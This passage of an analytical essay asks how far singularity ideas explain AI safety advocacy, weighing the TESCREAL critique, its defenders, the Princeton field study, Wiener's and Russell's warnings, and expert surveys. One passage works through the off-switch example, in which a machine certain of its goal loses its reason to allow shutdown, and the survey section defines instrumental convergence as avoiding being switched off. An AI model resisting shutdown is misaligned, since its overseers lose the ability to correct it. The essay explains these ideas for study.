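In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also claimed that these beliefs are "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". The two sets of beliefs do resemble each other, and extropians were already joking about the Rapture in 1996. The resemblance may help explain why readers who grew up with such stories found Kurzweil's forecast easy to accept, but it doesn't show that the forecast came from religion. Good arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion by asking what a machine that designs machines could do, and Vinge arrived at the idea of the singularity while trying to plot a story. People who are afraid of dying might also invent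 similar hopes without biblical influence.

Geraci's examples are mostly optimists. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies his reading to "doomers", who expect a superintelligence to destroy everybody. The reading fits them less well. In the ancient texts God is certain to win and the faithful are saved, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to save nobody and think governments could prevent it with a treaty. Their view is closer to how people think about nuclear war. Geraci's reading fits Yudkowsky's hopes in 2000 much better.

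### Seven ideologies in one acronym

The most widely discussed critique comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper, they asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any intellectual task. Their answer was a "TESCREAL bundle" of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that minds descended from ours will spread through the universe. Rationalists belong to a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking, and longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations.

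Gebru and Torres read what leading figures had written, followed journalists' reports on projects and funding, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, lists four things that they think the seven ideologies share:

- They descend from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism, and their communities overlap today.
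- Their followers expect either utopia or apocalypse.
- Their followers hold discriminatory attitudes and put great weight on IQ.
- Billionaires, including Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz, have given them money and influence.

Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can make an AGI safe, because engineers can't design tests for a machine with no defined purpose. They want companies to build systems for specific tasks instead. They also argue that talk of extinction lets a company call itself an AI safety organisation while selling unsafe products.

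Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that profit only partly explains the race to build AGI. In Torres's view, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the whole field of AI safety "emerged directly" out of the movement, and without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

The evidence about people and money supports part of this. Thiel invested early in DeepMind, when few investors thought general AI was a sensible bet. Beliefs probably mattered a good deal to who started such companies. Profit explains more of what followed. As Torres accepts, Google and Microsoft invested billions because they expected a return.

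Researchers were discussing ideas like AGI decades before the movement that Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates to the early 1990s. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop on machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, and in 1966 Minsky was writing about self-improving programs. The claim that nobody would be talking about AGI without that movement is therefore too strong.

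The eugenics argument also has some support. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians list in which he used a racial slur and endorsed the claim that Black people are less intelligent. These facts are good reasons to ask whose interests these people had in mind. But they don't explain why anyone fears AI, because no step in the argument about badly specified goals depends on differences between groups of people.

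*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the "humanity" in these visions leaves out Black and marginalised people, and that AI safety frameworks are designed internally without consulting the communities concerned. This objection would apply even if the singularity idea had not influenced the founders.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, covers much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that joins superintelligence, immortality and space colonies. He says it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, suits its promoters' businesses, and promises an escape from ordinary limits, including death. Becker argues that much of this conflicts with what scientists know about physics and biology. He is persuasive about Mars colonies and endless exponential growth. But a machine could do great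 harm without either, so these arguments don't answer the case for AI safety that doesn't depend on runaway AI progress.

Mollie Gleiberman offers a different explanation in *Effective Altruism*, where she describes the movement as a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She argues that the movement's leaders and funders made transhumanism respectable by replacing its optimism with concern about safety and existential risk. But this probably isn't how the concern began, because Yudkowsky turned to safety about a decade before effective altruism had a name. Effective altruists' early focus was on poverty and factory farming, according to Radical Philosophy's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, which is also critical of them. It seems more likely that they took the argument about AI from Bostrom and the rationalists, then gave it far more money than it had ever had.

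### The defenders' answers

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym describes assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

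Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Torres has since written that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as part of the movement. The correction is fair, but it makes the bundle less useful for explaining AI safety advocacy. If the bundle includes only people who care about AGI or the far future, belonging to it does little to explain why they care about AGI. It also can't explain why Yudkowsky campaigns for a ban and Andreessen campaigns against one, since both belong to it.

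James Hughes, who runs the IEET, and the researcher Eli Sennesh have called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory. They argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They discussed the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, who mostly describe open friendships and published grants. The point about left-wing transhumanists is sound, but it has little bearing on who founded or funded the AI safety organisations.

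Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Whether the philosophy matters depends on the size of the risk. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. A risk of one in a million amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary diseases cause in a year. At that level, the case for making AI a top priority depends on counting people who don't exist yet.

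Torres, one of Yudkowsky's harshest critics, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, as Brennan points out. The two want much the same policy for nearly opposite reasons.

The most general reply is that an argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail, but the dream has no bearing on whether benzene is a ring. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the critics' method against them by tracing their rhetoric to twentieth-century theological disputes. If the method can discredit either side, we can't use it to decide which is right.

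Origins do matter when people rely on how many experts agree. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher is twice as likely to worry about AI if the danger is real. Ten researchers who came to that view separately would multiply the odds that it is real by

2^10 = 1,024

If ten advocates had all taken the view from the same book, their agreement would count as roughly one independent opinion and would only double the odds that it is true. So the history can't refute the argument, but it affects how strongly the movement's size counts as evidence.

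### A community with its own books and prizes

The best evidence on how far the singularity idea explains AI safety advocacy comes from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in 2024 by Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They studied how people around AI safety form and maintain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

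Ahmed said on the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that her research team started in 2022 with the projects that Bankman-Fried's fund supported. Many of the people involved in those projects had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

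Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one. Its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas kept reaching people outside it. The study treats effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as the community's core ideas and traces their origins, but it does not include the singularity among them. By the 2020s, a student could join the field through a university club and a reading list without encountering the word "singularity", although the reading list began with a book about an intelligence explosion.

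Because the study began with one donor's grants, it was likely to find people connected to effective altruism. It also mostly leaves out other groups concerned about AI. It therefore describes well how this community works, but it can't show what share of all concern about AI comes from the community.

People inside the field have made similar complaints. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticised the methods of existential-risk studies, said that colleagues had discouraged them from publishing and that they had worried about losing funding. In the discussion under *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what they had been through and offered to help fund more criticism. His generous offer also shows how much even the critics depended on the movement's donors. *Epistemic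 Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests the more practical remedy of making researchers publish their materials and disclose their tests so that outsiders can check the claims.

One of Ahmed's observations suggests a cause other than the founders' influence. She said on Overthink that when ChatGPT came out, many people on the fringes of these communities who had been sceptical suddenly became very concerned. They already knew the arguments, so they changed their minds because of a machine they could try for themselves. Ahmed considers the release a marketing stunt.

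### Warnings that came from elsewhere

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, gave the central warning in the journal *Science* in 1960. He wrote that if we use a machine we can't effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He compared such a machine to the magic in old tales that grants wishes literally. He also cited Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel, as evidence that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", a phrase that Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes. Machines could also, he wrote, act too fast for people to stop them.

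Wiener's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and he published it five years before Good's best-known paper and more than thirty before Vinge's. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. No campaign followed, so a sound argument from a famous scientist was evidently not enough to start a movement. Forty years later, believers in the singularity had the sense of urgency, and eventually the donors, to start one.

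Stuart Russell came to the subject through mainstream AI research. In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, he and Peter Norvig already asked what would happen if the field succeeded. In 1998 he proposed having machines learn what people want by watching what they do. He later based his answer to Wiener's problem on this idea, proposing a machine that is uncertain about its own goal.

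Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in 2016 why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it waits for the owner, who knows which is true and will switch it off if the plan is bad, the average result is

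0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, unless it becomes certain about its goal or the owner misjudges too many plans. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that neither the problem nor the remedy requires the machine to improve itself.

Russell also drew on the singularity tradition, however. In April 2014 he wrote an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which attracted much attention, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). The article credits Good with the idea that machines could repeatedly improve their own design, and Vinge with the word "singularity" for the result. So Russell seems to have developed his account of the technical problem largely on his own, but used Good's argument to explain why it was urgent.

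Work on algorithmic harm began with systems already in use, not with the ideas of Vinge or Kurzweil. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Other researchers studied biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, often before anyone called such work "AI safety".

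How much the singularity idea explains depends partly on what counts as AI safety, which is still in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, a large part of the field never had anything to do with the singularity. But they note that researchers and organisations often use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The singularity tradition is close to the centre of the field under that narrower definition.

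AI safety and AI ethics research are still mostly separate. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that researchers in each field mainly work with others in their own field. Some organisations take both sets of concerns seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks matter, but rejects AGI as the only focus because highly capable models already need urgent governance.

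### What other AI researchers think

A late 2023 survey gives some idea of how far concern has spread beyond the founders. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. These researchers are far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, but 5% is still a high risk for an outcome this severe.

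Researchers in Grace's 2016 survey, years before ChatGPT, also gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. But the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2023. The 2016 survey came after *Superintelligence* and the 2015 open letter, so it doesn't show what researchers would have thought without them.

These figures have other weaknesses. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also comes from the community around MIRI. Small changes in the wording of the questions changed the answers, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

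Respondents to the 2023 survey also considered the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly right, but fewer than a third called it likely. Many researchers therefore take Good's idea of a runaway seriously without being convinced by it.

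The researchers were more worried about nearer dangers. About 86% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Many researchers worry about both present harms and future catastrophes, though people often treat them as rival causes in public arguments.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts shows that concern about AI risk has spread further than the founders' vocabulary. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that machines with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps people who are already worried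 are more likely to read them.
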